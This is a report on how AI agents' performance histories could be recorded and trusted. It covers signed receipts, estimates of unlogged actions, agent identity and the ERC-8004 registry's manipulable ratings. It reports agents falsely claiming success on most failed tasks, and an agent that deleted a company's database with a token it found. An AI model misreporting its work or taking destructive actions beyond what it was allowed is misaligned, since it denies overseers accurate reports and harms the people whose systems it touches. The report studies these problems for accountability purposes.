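When an agent acts on someone else's system, the system's operator can write the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The receipt gives the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the request succeeded. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Under this protocol, Railway would have signed a receipt for the deletion, and the agent could not have forged or erased that receipt.

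Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent uses is honest. A service could sign false receipts for a friendly operator or reissue an old one. If the agent deletes files on its operator's computer, no receipt exists because no outside service is involved. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

The encryption makes Sello more useful to an agent's owner than to strangers. A buyer comparing agents would have to ask each owner to decrypt the receipts. The buyer could count an agent's receipts without decrypting them, because each has a readable label derived from the agent's access token. But the count would miss any work the agent did under a second token that the owner didn't disclose.

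A reader may not receive all of an agent's receipts, even if those received are genuine. If the log holds twenty receipts for an agent and the log's keeper returns only ten, all ten still pass their inclusion proofs. Figuera suggests three solutions. The keeper could sign a statement that the list is complete, which would become evidence against the keeper if another receipt turned up. The reader could download the whole log and search it. Or services could send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding one would require all their keepers to collude. Sello does not yet guarantee any of these.

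### Estimating what no log recorded

Outsiders can estimate how many actions are missing from every log by checking how much several incomplete logs overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log caught 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the actions, its 60 entries are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

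N ≈ (80 × 60) / 48 = 100

Together the logs contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, so about eight are in neither.

This works only if actions missing from one log are no more likely than the rest to be missing from the other. Suppose both logs failed during an outage in which the agent took another 100 actions. The counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 200.

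Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a system that actually lost records. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run. Two of the logs passed through relays that Theodoro shut down at the same time for 15 to 45 seconds. A third record showed the end state of the agents' working environment and outgoing messages. A separate ledger, hidden from the estimator, held the true count of actions. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the three records.

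With the end-state record, the estimator's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Without it, the interval did so in only 10, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average, because both relayed logs had lost records in the same outage. The end-state record missed about two fifths of the actions, including changes that the agents later overwrote, but it still helped because its gaps had a different cause.

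The 277 runs leave out 23 of the 300 Theodoro planned, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop that ran the test. If all 23 counted as failures, the success rate would be just under 90%, and the test would no longer clearly meet the target Theodoro set in advance.

The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record did not capture. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. In another, matching entries by what the action did, rather than by an exact identifier, reduced the success rate to 40%. Theodoro concludes that auditors must examine how the logs work, because the estimate does not reveal these failures. No estimate is needed if a trustworthy counter numbers every action at its source.

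These results concern accidental loss. An operator who wanted to hide an agent's action would remove it from every log they could edit, and the method cannot handle the deliberate removal of the same actions from multiple logs. Even an accurate estimate that eight actions are missing cannot show whether one of them deleted a database.

### Who decides how a job turned out?

A performance history also needs outcomes, and agents' own reports of them are unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tasks in simulated personal apps, where the state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. *RUIBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents that control robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming the task was complete, and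 Codex ended 70.9% of its failed attempts that way. These percentages are shares of failures, not of all tasks, so false claims of success will be rare for an agent that seldom fails.

Asking a second AI model to judge the work does not fully solve the problem. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. Checking each action is not enough either, because a robot can make each movement correctly and still fail the task. When *RUIBench* told agents which actions had failed, the share of failed attempts that they reported as complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

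A faithful log can also contain a false outcome. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return to an online shop. The researchers had forged a reply reporting success, and the agent declared the job done without checking the order's status. A complete log of the agent's traffic would have shown the request and a reply reporting success. A receipt signed by the shop would have been harder to forge, but it would have shown only that the shop accepted the return, not that it refunded the customer.

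It is safer to check what the agent was supposed to change. Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the log. Their ledger of messages contained the same false results, because the harness had sent them to the model. But they had also recorded the code that each test program returns when it finishes, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

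Many jobs have no such code. A customer can say whether a booking system works, but may exaggerate a fault to get a refund. The operator usually knows more than the customer, but gains from a good result. An automatic test avoids both conflicts of interest if the parties can agree on one. Zhao's advice to fix the rule for a verdict before anyone reads the evidence applies to outcomes too, so the parties should choose the test, and who will run it, before the agent starts work.

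Some harm appears long after a job has passed its test. A coding agent might leave a security hole that attackers find a year later. Suppose 1% of an agent's jobs eventually fail, but only half of those failures appear within a month. A record of month-old jobs would show a failure rate of 0.5%. An agent whose workload is growing fast would keep looking safer than it is, because most of its jobs would be recent.

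A record can keep each outcome open until a set review date, and readers can compare jobs of the same age. If nobody has reported by that date, the outcome should count as unknown, because counting silence as success would reward operators whose customers don't report back.

A blockchain still needs someone or something to report outcomes that happen outside it. The computers that maintain the blockchain can recompute a hash or confirm a payment on the chain, because they hold the data, but they cannot observe whether a parcel arrived or a database works. A person, company or sensor, which blockchain developers call an oracle, has to report that. The computers can check only who signed the report and whether it has the right form.

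Using several oracles protects against a dishonest one, but not against a mistake they all make. For example, ten honest reporters looking at PocketOS's screen on 25 April 2026 would all have recorded that the backups were gone.

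## Whose record is it when an agent can be updated, copied, sold or replaced?

A complete and accurate history helps a buyer only if it describes the agent now on offer. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database combined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor's software, and PocketOS's files and credentials. If Cursor switched to another model a month later, a buyer would have to decide whether the deletion still counted against Cursor, and whether it counted against every other product that used Opus 4.6.

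### What can carry a history

A history can belong to the model, a configuration (the model plus its instructions and tools), one running copy, a cryptographic key, or the operator. Updating, copying or selling the agent affects the record's worth differently in each case.

| The history belongs to | After an update | After copying | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The old record is only indirect evidence about the new version | All copies add to one record | The record describes the model, but not the new owner's instructions or tools |
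| The configuration | Any change to the model, instructions or tools starts a new record | Exact copies can share a record if they do similar work | The record stays useful if the buyer changes nothing |
| One running copy | The memory continues, but behaviour may change | Both copies have the same past and separate futures | The record moves with the memory, and the buyer can change the rest |
| A cryptographic key | Readers see no change | Several agents can sign with one key and mix their records | Whoever gets the key gets the record |
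| The operator | The record continues across versions | The record covers all the operator's agents | The seller keeps the old record, and the agent's later work counts towards the buyer's |

An agent's configuration is the best basis for predicting what it will do, and its operator is the best basis for holding someone responsible. A key is easy to check but gives a reader little information, because a valid signature does not show which model the agent is running. In a discussion of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's developer forum, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity did not include its language model, although the model strongly affects behaviour. One of the standard's supporters replied that services which depend on a particular model could have someone verify it, and that the rest could rely on reputation. But ratings reveal a bad change of model only after it has harmed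 some customers.

Customers may not notice the change. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents whose operator had given them a persona in the system prompt, a model's standing instructions. Once the prompt no longer stated the persona, agents could still carry on the conversation appropriately but answer as the underlying model, Claude, when asked who was speaking. Fifteen earlier turns of conversation did not prevent this. The study covers one family of models and one software setup.

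*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and remains the same agent when its model changes. This definition suits a user who wants an assistant to resume unfinished work on another server. It is less useful to a buyer, because a new model can behave differently even with the old one's memories.

Copying greatly helps record keeping, because a shared record can combine evidence from many copies. Suppose a configuration runs a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks, and each copy does 100 tasks a day. One copy would make this mistake about once every 100 days, but a thousand copies would make it about ten times a day, so a shared record would reveal the problem almost immediately.

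*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with aviation, where a tail number leads to the history of one aircraft and other records cover its whole type. The paper proposes IDs for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. An ID could link to past incidents involving that instance, its user, its version of the system, or all versions. The paper also warns that instances of the same system can behave differently because of their instructions, an attack or a malfunction. The PocketOS deletion, for example, depended on a token that happened to be in the company's files, so a pooled record from other customers might have understated the risk at that company.

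Copies can also make it hard to work out who acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the home ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

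Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. A performance history ideally needs both, so that someone is accountable for the agent's past actions and those actions help predict its future behavior. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each new instance's ID to that of the instance that created it, which would help investigators trace copies to their source.

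### Starting again under a new name

An operator whose agent has a bad record can drop the agent's identity and register the agent under a new one, which economists call whitewashing. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes "negative credentials", signed statements of misbehaviour that would stay linked to an agent. But the proposal also lets anyone create an identity by generating a new pair of keys, so an operator could leave the statements behind with the old pair.

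*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how much a community of strangers loses when identities are free. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name did in the past, but players can take new names for free.

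If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just broken the rules. When new names are free, a player can cheat, gain an extra 1, and return as a newcomer. The community can discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans sometimes cheat them, and a newcomer who is cheated gets −1 instead of 1. If players rarely leave the game, veterans need to cheat newcomers only slightly more than half the time, because cheating them half the time already creates an expected loss of 1, which cancels the gain from cheating and returning under a new name.

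Genuine newcomers bear the same penalty, although they have done nothing wrong. Each player loses about half a unit over a lifetime, which is about 5% of what full cooperation would yield for players who stay ten rounds on average.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and come back under new names. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. If nobody made mistakes, people could instead trust every newcomer and agree to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. But in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so that agreement would soon end all cooperation. Free identities therefore lead to some distrust of newcomers.

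### When cheating pays

Every round of Friedman and Resnick's game has the same stakes, but an agent with a good record can attract larger jobs. Its operator then has more to lose by cheating, but can also steal more.

Suppose an operator expects to earn 100 by keeping its agent honest, including the fee for the current job. If it cheats on this job and restarts the agent under a new name, it expects to earn 60 afterwards, so cheating is profitable if it can take more than 40 from the job. If customers trusted newcomers more, restarting might be worth 95, and taking 6 would be enough. If the operator had instead deposited a stake of 30 that it loses by cheating, and the original figures applied, it would have to take more than 70.

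*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice more fully. It describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, shows how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity, M, shows how much evidence supports them. Demand for the agent, v, rises with both, so a perfect score from three customers attracts less work than the same score from three thousand. Demand is zero if either number is zero, and better ratings increase it more when the record is longer.

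In each period, whoever controls the agent can keep it honest and choose how much effort to put into quality. Alternatively, they can cheat once and restart with a low level and maturity. Cheating pays if:

(θ − s)v − k + βV<sub>new</sub> > fv − c(sv) + max(βV<sub>next</sub> − e)

The left side is the value of cheating, and the right side is the value of staying honest:

- **θ** is the share of the entrusted value that a cheat can take, and **f** is the honest fee, both per unit of demand.
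- **s** is the stake per unit of demand, and **c(sv)** is the cost of keeping that money locked up.
- **k** is the cost of restarting.
- **e** is the cost of effort, and "max" means that the operator chooses the most profitable amount of effort.
- **V<sub>new</sub>** and **V<sub>next</sub>** are the values of future business after restarting and after staying honest.
- **β** is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the next period counts compared with this one.

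Demand raises both sides, so a better reputation can make cheating either more or less attractive. When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the total fee per unit of demand from staying honest forever.

In the main numerical example, an operator can take 0.7 per unit of demand by cheating, and the honest fee is 0.06. If β is 0.9, honest work eventually earns 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 per unit, less than cheating earns immediately. Restarting costs 0.05, which keeps operators with little demand honest, but the slow-change formula implies that cheating pays once demand passes about 45% of its maximum. If β is 0.95, honest work earns 1.2 per unit and cheating never pays. A buyer with an unusually large job should ask what the operator would lose by cheating, because a high score alone may not protect the buyer.

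Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a grid of 300 by 300 possible reputations and measured the share of the grid where cheating pays. Raising the stake or β generally reduced that share. The share was also generally smaller when cheats had to restart under a new name than when they kept the old name with worse ratings, because the old name retained some of the value of its long record. Letting an established agent cheat and keep most of its standing can therefore be a worse problem for a marketplace than whitewashing. The slow-change formula matched the full solution closely when new evidence had a weight of 0.1% in each period, but became less accurate as the weight rose to 20%.

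The model assumes that cheating always damages the reputation and costs the operator its stake. In the simpler example, if half of all thefts went unnoticed, the expected loss from cheating, and therefore the size of theft needed to tempt the operator, would fall from 70 to 35. Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested the model on data from real markets for agents.

### The side effects of stakes

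A stake makes honest work less profitable because the operator cannot use the money for anything else. Suppose locking up the 30 reduced the value of carrying on from 100 to 95, but restarting was still worth 60 because a new agent handles little business and needs only a small stake. The operator would then be tempted by any job from which it could take more than 65, instead of 70.

If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can even increase the temptation to cheat for agents in heavy demand. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-change case, this never makes an honest operator cheat as long as honest work remains profitable. They don't resolve what happens when locking up the stake costs more than the fee, but they warn that stakes that large might encourage cheating.

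Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, if an operator never cheats, a larger stake never increases its effort and may reduce it. Good work attracts more customers, but serving them requires a larger stake, so each customer is worth less to the operator. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A marketplace could also pay interest on stakes, or accept assets that have few other uses as stakes.

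Somebody has to decide when an operator forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds because a fee needs no central authority to judge misconduct. A contributor to the ERC-8004 discussion argued that a bond without a way to settle disputes would give most applications too little security.

### Selling a good name

The threat of losing future business does not deter an operator that plans to close next week, but the operator still has a reason to protect its agent's reputation if it can sell the agent's name and key. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately keeps owners honest until they leave. A ban on sales could therefore make agents more dangerous in their last weeks of operation.

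If records can be sold, dishonest operators may buy good ones. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. In the model, if customers cannot see changes of ownership, names are always traded, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) adds that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. Someone who could steal 90 from a single job could profitably pay 80 for the name that wins it, and an operator about to close might sell at that price.

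The trade in names could continue even if customers could see each sale. Deb's *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (2012) shows that customers can rationally continue to trust a good name after they see it change hands, and that competent firms can set themselves apart by buying such names. But the buyer of an agent can replace its model and instructions immediately after the sale. Customers would need to know about those changes as well as the new owner, particularly where a registry lets owners transfer an agent's entry as a token.

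### What the remedies cost

Tying each agent to a legal person makes a bad record harder to escape. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent have a permanent identifier and a named human owner who is accountable for it. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold its own property, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. Owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only after it appeared in a public record.

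Customers could then see when a company is sold, and if an owner starts a new one, they could look up the owner's earlier companies. An owner could still hide by finding someone who agrees to be named as the owner instead. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to guard its money and share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so that the company comes to act as a single agent. They base this on an analogy with ordinary firms, and no experiments support it yet.

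Registration would burden newcomers with fees and paperwork, especially hobbyists and very small firms. People who need anonymity would lose more. Friedman and Resnick mention whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised diseases. Someone who sends an agent to ask about HIV treatment may not want a public record that links the question to their legal name.

Chan and colleagues propose IDs that could reveal a user's identity only to government authorities. They recommend that services continue to accept agents without IDs, although a payment service might limit how many requests such agents can make. A digital signature from the issuer would expose an altered or forged ID, but preventing an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers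 could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

An operator can post a stake or pay an entry fee without giving a name, provided the payment is anonymous. But Friedman and Resnick show that a fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats can exclude honest people with less money. An honest operator eventually gets a stake back, but must still have the money at the start.

A marketplace can instead give new agents only small jobs until they have built up a record. This suits people who need anonymity, because they only have to keep using the same pseudonym. However, honest newcomers lose work. Friedman and Resnick found that slow starts waste more than dues do, because nobody benefits from a job a newcomer wasn't allowed to take, whereas a newcomer's discount at least benefits the customer. A patient operator can also build up records under dozens of identities at once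 and keep the spares until it needs them.

Version-stamped records deal with updates rather than fraud. Each entry would name the model's version and include hashes of the agent's instructions and tools, so readers could give less weight to results from older versions. But every update would make an established agent partly a newcomer. A small operator might never do enough work with one version to build a useful record, and might delay a safety fix to protect the record it has. The hashes could also expose people who use several pseudonyms, because reusing unusual instructions would produce the same hash under each one. Mixing a different secret into the hashes for each pseudonym would prevent this.

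Friedman and Resnick's solution is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An issuer checks the person's real identity and then signs the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The issuer knows who has a pseudonym but not which one. Other players distrust anyone who lacks a signed pseudonym, and in the model this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without dues or fees. An issuer could still guess who owns a pseudonym if it appeared just after someone applied, so holders should wait a random time before using theirs.

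The issuer would have to certify operators rather than agents, because anyone can copy software. It would also have to treat companies with the same owner as one operator, or a cheat could form a new company and apply again. Newcomers would get a fair start only if they had identity documents the issuer accepted. An operator whom customers blamed unfairly could not get a second certified pseudonym, and a dishonest operator could still sell its key.

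## What do the first public agent registries show?

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for public agent registries, has no issuer to limit each person to one pseudonym. Anyone can register an agent, or open another account to rate one, for the price of a blockchain transaction. The standard's contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By mid-May, they held more than 300,000 registrations and ratings across three blockchains, and these records are open to researchers.

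### What goes on the chain

The standard describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a transferable numbered token and a pointer to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact points. The reputation registry holds clients' ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent's owner asks a chosen validator to examine a job, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the work with its own money at stake, or check a certificate from a trusted execution environment.

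For each rating, the reputation contract stores only a number, its decimal places, two short labels called tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn the rating. Withdrawn ratings stay visible. Any comment, task description or proof of payment goes into a separate file, and the transaction's log keeps a link to that file and the file's hash. An operator can store a registration file on the blockchain or on an ordinary website, where later edits leave no trace on the chain.

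Ethereum's earlier drafts gave agents control over who could rate them. In the first, from August 2025, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it. The chain recorded only the authorisation, and the client published the rating elsewhere. A later draft moved ratings onto the chain as scores from 0 to 100. It still required the agent's signed permission, which named the client and had an expiry date.

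The deployed contract does not require permission to submit a rating. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an explorer for the registries, documents the submission function, which has no field for permission. The contract rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and from accounts the owner has authorised to manage the agent. A rating can be a positive or negative number of almost any size.

With the permission dropped, an agent can no longer refuse it to clients who seem likely to complain, but a rival can now lower an agent's score without that agent's consent. The permission would not have stopped a dishonest operator from authorising accounts of its own, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are still possible according to the later draft.

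Reviewers don't have to provide much information. On 30 January 2026, an account gave agent 14645 a score of 80 and commented, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The entry, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), has no tags and no reference to a task or payment. The comment seems to be about the standard rather than anything the agent did.

### Registered agents and working agents

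*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum were registered in 7.7 hours and that 394 accounts owned all of them. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of these agents had a pointer to a registration file, but Liu could retrieve and read only 72 of the files.

The most detailed study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from each chain's launch to 13 May 2026. The last five rows of the table concern evidence, cost and suspected Sybils.

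| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
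| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

Of 173,473 registered agents, roughly 12,000, or 7%, had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. This is only a rough guide to how many agents worked. The study's summary describes the services as "live", but the study checked only that the file declared one. It also excluded files whose type label did not exactly match the standard's. This ruled out a quarter of Base's agents, some of which may have worked.

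Many of the other registrations are placeholders or near-copies. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never received a pointer to a file, compared with 37% on Base. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had valid files, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

Ownership is also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1% of owners' accounts hold 58.5% of the agents. Some large holdings have an innocent explanation, because platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

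*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum post by OB-David, extended the Ethereum count to 9 June. About 95% of agents had never received a rating from any client, and agents rarely rated each other. One reader replied that agents might be working together without recording it on Ethereum, where transactions are expensive. That could explain the low numbers, but a registry that omits most of an agent's work would still be a poor record of its performance.

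### What the ratings measure

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a stranger can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same quantity on the same scale.
- A small number of hostile ratings cannot move the average wherever an attacker wants.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain from it.

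They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of them.

The ratings fail the first condition because the number can mean almost anything. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both recorded on the chain as 560, although a high number is bad for response time and good for revenue. Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100 on Base, of which 730 were revenue figures.

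Filtering ratings by tag is of limited help, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but at least a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers evidently scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

Almost no ratings cite a payment or a task. A reviewer might have used an agent without adding evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402, the payment system for agents, uses. Only 6.2% had, and they submitted 5.1% of the ratings. Even they may have paid a different agent from the one they rated.

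Some of the other reviewers may still have had real contact with the agents. A client can use a free service, and a monitoring program doesn't have to buy anything to test whether an agent responds. In Liu's data, one account submitted 645 of the 980 ratings. Nearly all of its ratings were about whether agents were running or trustworthy, and Liu thinks it was an automated monitor.

Ratings are harder to explain when the agent offered no way to reach it. Liu found ratings for 628 agents, at most 72 of which had a readable registration file. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no pointer to a registration file when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data. Clients could have found some of these agents in other ways, but probably not thousands of them.

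### The price of a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to τ. Because the contract barely limits the size of a rating, a single rating of x is enough:

x = (n + 1)τ − nm

If an agent has four ratings that average 80, an attacker who wants to raise the average to 90 must submit a fifth rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 80 = 130.

If ratings could not exceed 100, the attacker would instead need k ratings of 100, rounding up:

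k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

In the same example, k is 4 × 10 / 10 = 4. The eight ratings then total 320 + 400 = 720 and average 90. At the median prices in the table, the four added ratings would cost about one cent on Base and 22 cents on Ethereum. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent would need only one rating of 100 to reach 90.

An attacker can also use the first formula to ruin a score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

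If ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, this attack would be harder but still cheap. Pushing the same agent below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero and cost about 46 cents at Base's prices. The attacker could submit them all from one account, because the contract accepts repeated ratings. One account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

To estimate what an attacker could gain, Xiong and colleagues looked at payments to agents on Base. Among agents with payments the researchers could attribute to them, the median total over about three months was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. The ratio is large because ratings cost so little, but the amount is small. It is also what an agent earned, which may differ from what an attacker could steal.

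Payments between agents are generally small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. The low cost of manipulation would matter much more if people used these scores to award larger jobs.

### Reviewers with the same funder

An operator can easily evade the ban on rating their own agent by opening a new account and rating from there. A new account usually needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each reviewer and traced the funding back to its root. They flagged reviewers who shared a root as possible Sybils. They linked accounts across chains and excluded funders that were contracts.

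Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, only about 5,500 agents on the three chains, or 3% of all registered agents, had any rating.

The behaviour of some groups of reviewers strongly suggests coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of these ratings. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then made no further transactions. The researchers found this group by tracing the contract's operator, because their main test leaves out reviewers funded by contracts.

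A common funder alone is much weaker evidence. Thousands of unrelated people may buy their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, which can send it to them from an ordinary account. A platform may also give new users enough currency to cover their fees. The study does not give a false-positive rate or mention excluding exchanges' accounts. Tracing funds through several accounts and across chains also makes accidental links more likely.

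The study's figures give some reason to suspect false positives. The test flagged all 40 Ethereum ratings that cited a payment or a task, compared with 41% of the others. On Base, 770 ratings had some payment proof, and the test flagged all but 57 of them. Of those 770, 669 cited a code that matches an actual payment, so the test must have flagged at least 612 ratings backed by actual payments.

The published figures do not show which of several possible explanations is right. Reviewers could have copied the codes from other people's payments, operators could have paid their own agents, or the reviewers could have been real customers whose accounts a platform had funded. All but one of the 669 payments went through the same escrow service, which holds a customer's money until a job is finished.

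The same doubt applies to the finding that Ethereum's flagged reviewers favoured agents with valid files and declared services. Flagged ratings affected 81% of the rated agents in this group. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers chose the agents most likely to win business, but agents that work also attract real customers, and satisfied customers who use the same exchange would produce a similar pattern.

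On the other two chains, the flagged ratings tended to lower scores, which does not look like promotion. The size of the effect on Base is uncertain because the study's main table gives a median reduction of 9 points, while a breakdown in its appendix gives 0.2. The appendix also gives slightly different shares of agents left without ratings (15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%). *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting agents' payments, quotes these figures and calls the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns", which fairly describes what the test can establish.

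For someone reading an average, it matters more that the reviewers are independent than that they are honest. A monitoring company that rates agents from 50 accounts may be honest, but its 50 ratings are one opinion. The test can also miss cheats, who could fund each account separately through an exchange. Regardless of the test's results, the low cost, inconsistent scales and missing evidence are enough to make a plain average of the ratings unreliable.

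### Who should filter the ratings?

The standard's designers never intended a plain average of ratings to measure trust. In Ethereum's later 2025 draft, the protocol's role is to make signals public in a common format, and others are expected to build reputation systems from them. Callers of the deployed contract's summary function must list the reviewers whose ratings it should count, so an attacker can influence the result only if the caller includes the attacker's account.

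When computing scores, Quicknode's explorer already ignores withdrawn ratings, ratings outside the range 0 to 100, and ratings whose tags it doesn't recognise as scores. In the worked example, these rules would exclude the single rating of 130 but not the four ratings of 100.

The designers have good reason to let others choose the scoring formula, because a buyer who needs quick answers and one who needs accurate answers should not have to use the same one. Publishing the raw ratings also let outsiders discover these problems, which might not have been possible on a private marketplace.

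However, none of the 29,444 ratings on BNB Smart Chain cites a payment or a task, so a filter cannot use this evidence to identify real customers. Xiong and colleagues also report that the services the designers expected to assess reviewers do not yet exist. The registry was meant to help buyers who know nobody in the market, but these buyers are the least likely to know which reviewers to list in a filter.

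Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide placeholders.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit, range and direction, and create a standard tag for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or an average that discards extreme values, enforce each tag's range, limit each reviewer's influence, and give more weight to scores that rest on many reviewers with evidence.
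4. Require each rating to cite an interaction that others can verify, or at least report ratings with and without such evidence separately.
5. Make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them.
6. Provide a default defence against Sybils, including limits on the combined influence of accounts with the same funder.

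The first two changes would make the registry easier to read without excluding honest users. Using a median would keep the single rating of 130 from distorting the score, but would do little against an attacker with many accounts. If an agent had four ratings of 80 and an attacker added four of 100, the median would rise to 90, and a fifth rating of 100 would raise it to 100.

Requiring proof of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but an operator could pay its own agent from a second account and recover everything except the fees. The requirement would also exclude ratings from monitors and users of free services. A limit on accounts with the same funder could block ratings from real customers who funded their accounts through the same exchange. More complex scoring rules may handle some of these problems better.

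Some projects have already made similar changes. Xiong and colleagues mention a modified version of the contracts that limits ratings to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa that calculates its own score. These changes help only those projects' users. The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the study after receiving comments.

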